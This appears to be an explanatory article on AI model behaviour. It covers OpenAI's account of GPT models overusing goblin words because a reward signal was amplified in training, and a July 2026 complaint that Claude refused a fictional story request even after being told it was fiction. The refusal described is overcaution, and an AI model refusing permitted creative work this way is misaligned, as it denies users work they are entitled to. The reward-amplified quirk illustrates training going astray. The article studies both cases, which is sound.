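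There is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it had never offered Nerdy. The size of the effect is harder to determine. OpenAI measured mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. In PC Gamer's figures for the released models, however, mentions rose fortyfold with Nerdy and less than doubled with the default personality. The comparison between releases also reflects everything else OpenAI changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which may explain the difference, but OpenAI's account doesn't discuss it.

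Outsiders had come fairly close to identifying the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had suggested that a few of the people rating replies must have loved goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. OpenAI blamed a signal built for one personality and did not mention such raters, but Alexander was right that training had amplified a small preference.

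### Why OpenAI was slow to act, and what it changed

OpenAI wrote that most faults in a model show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measurement, but that this one did not. A model can mention a goblin in a good answer, and nobody would have thought to write a test for goblins in advance.

A provider could compare the frequency of every word in two versions before release. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it would need a significance threshold of about one in a million to avoid false alarms. Detecting the same rise would then take about four times as many replies as at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Staff would still have to decide which of the words whose frequency had really changed mattered. OpenAI wrote that its researchers had gained new tools for auditing model behaviour from the investigation, but did not describe them in detail.

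OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so for that model it relied on the instruction in Codex. PC Gamer compared the instruction to a sticking plaster, which is fair for GPT-5.5 but leaves out the changes to training. OpenAI also published a command for Codex users who wanted the instruction removed.

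### A complaint about Claude in July

In July 2026, Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) complained that over the previous few weeks Claude had become quicker to refuse requests and to suspect bad intentions. The writer had asked for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after the writer explained that it was fiction. When the writer repeated the prompts in a new conversation, Claude agreed.

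This second attempt weakens the case for a change. If the same prompts can bring either a refusal or a story, the one refusal in July and the easier time in June may both have been chance. The writer mentions many similar threads on Reddit, and a poll in the article asked whether readers had noticed Claude pushing back harder. The poll had drawn 631 votes, but the question was leading, and people who read an article with that title are not a random sample of Claude's users. This evidence doesn't settle whether Claude changed.

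The claim would not be hard to test with access to both the older and the newer model. If refusals of such requests had risen from 10 to 30 per cent, about 60 conversations with each model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The test would need a definition of refusal, because Claude sometimes complied but added a warning, or fulfilled a slightly altered version of the request. The writer had also grown tired of Claude's "honest notes", and anyone with enough saved chats could count those as easily as mentions of goblins.
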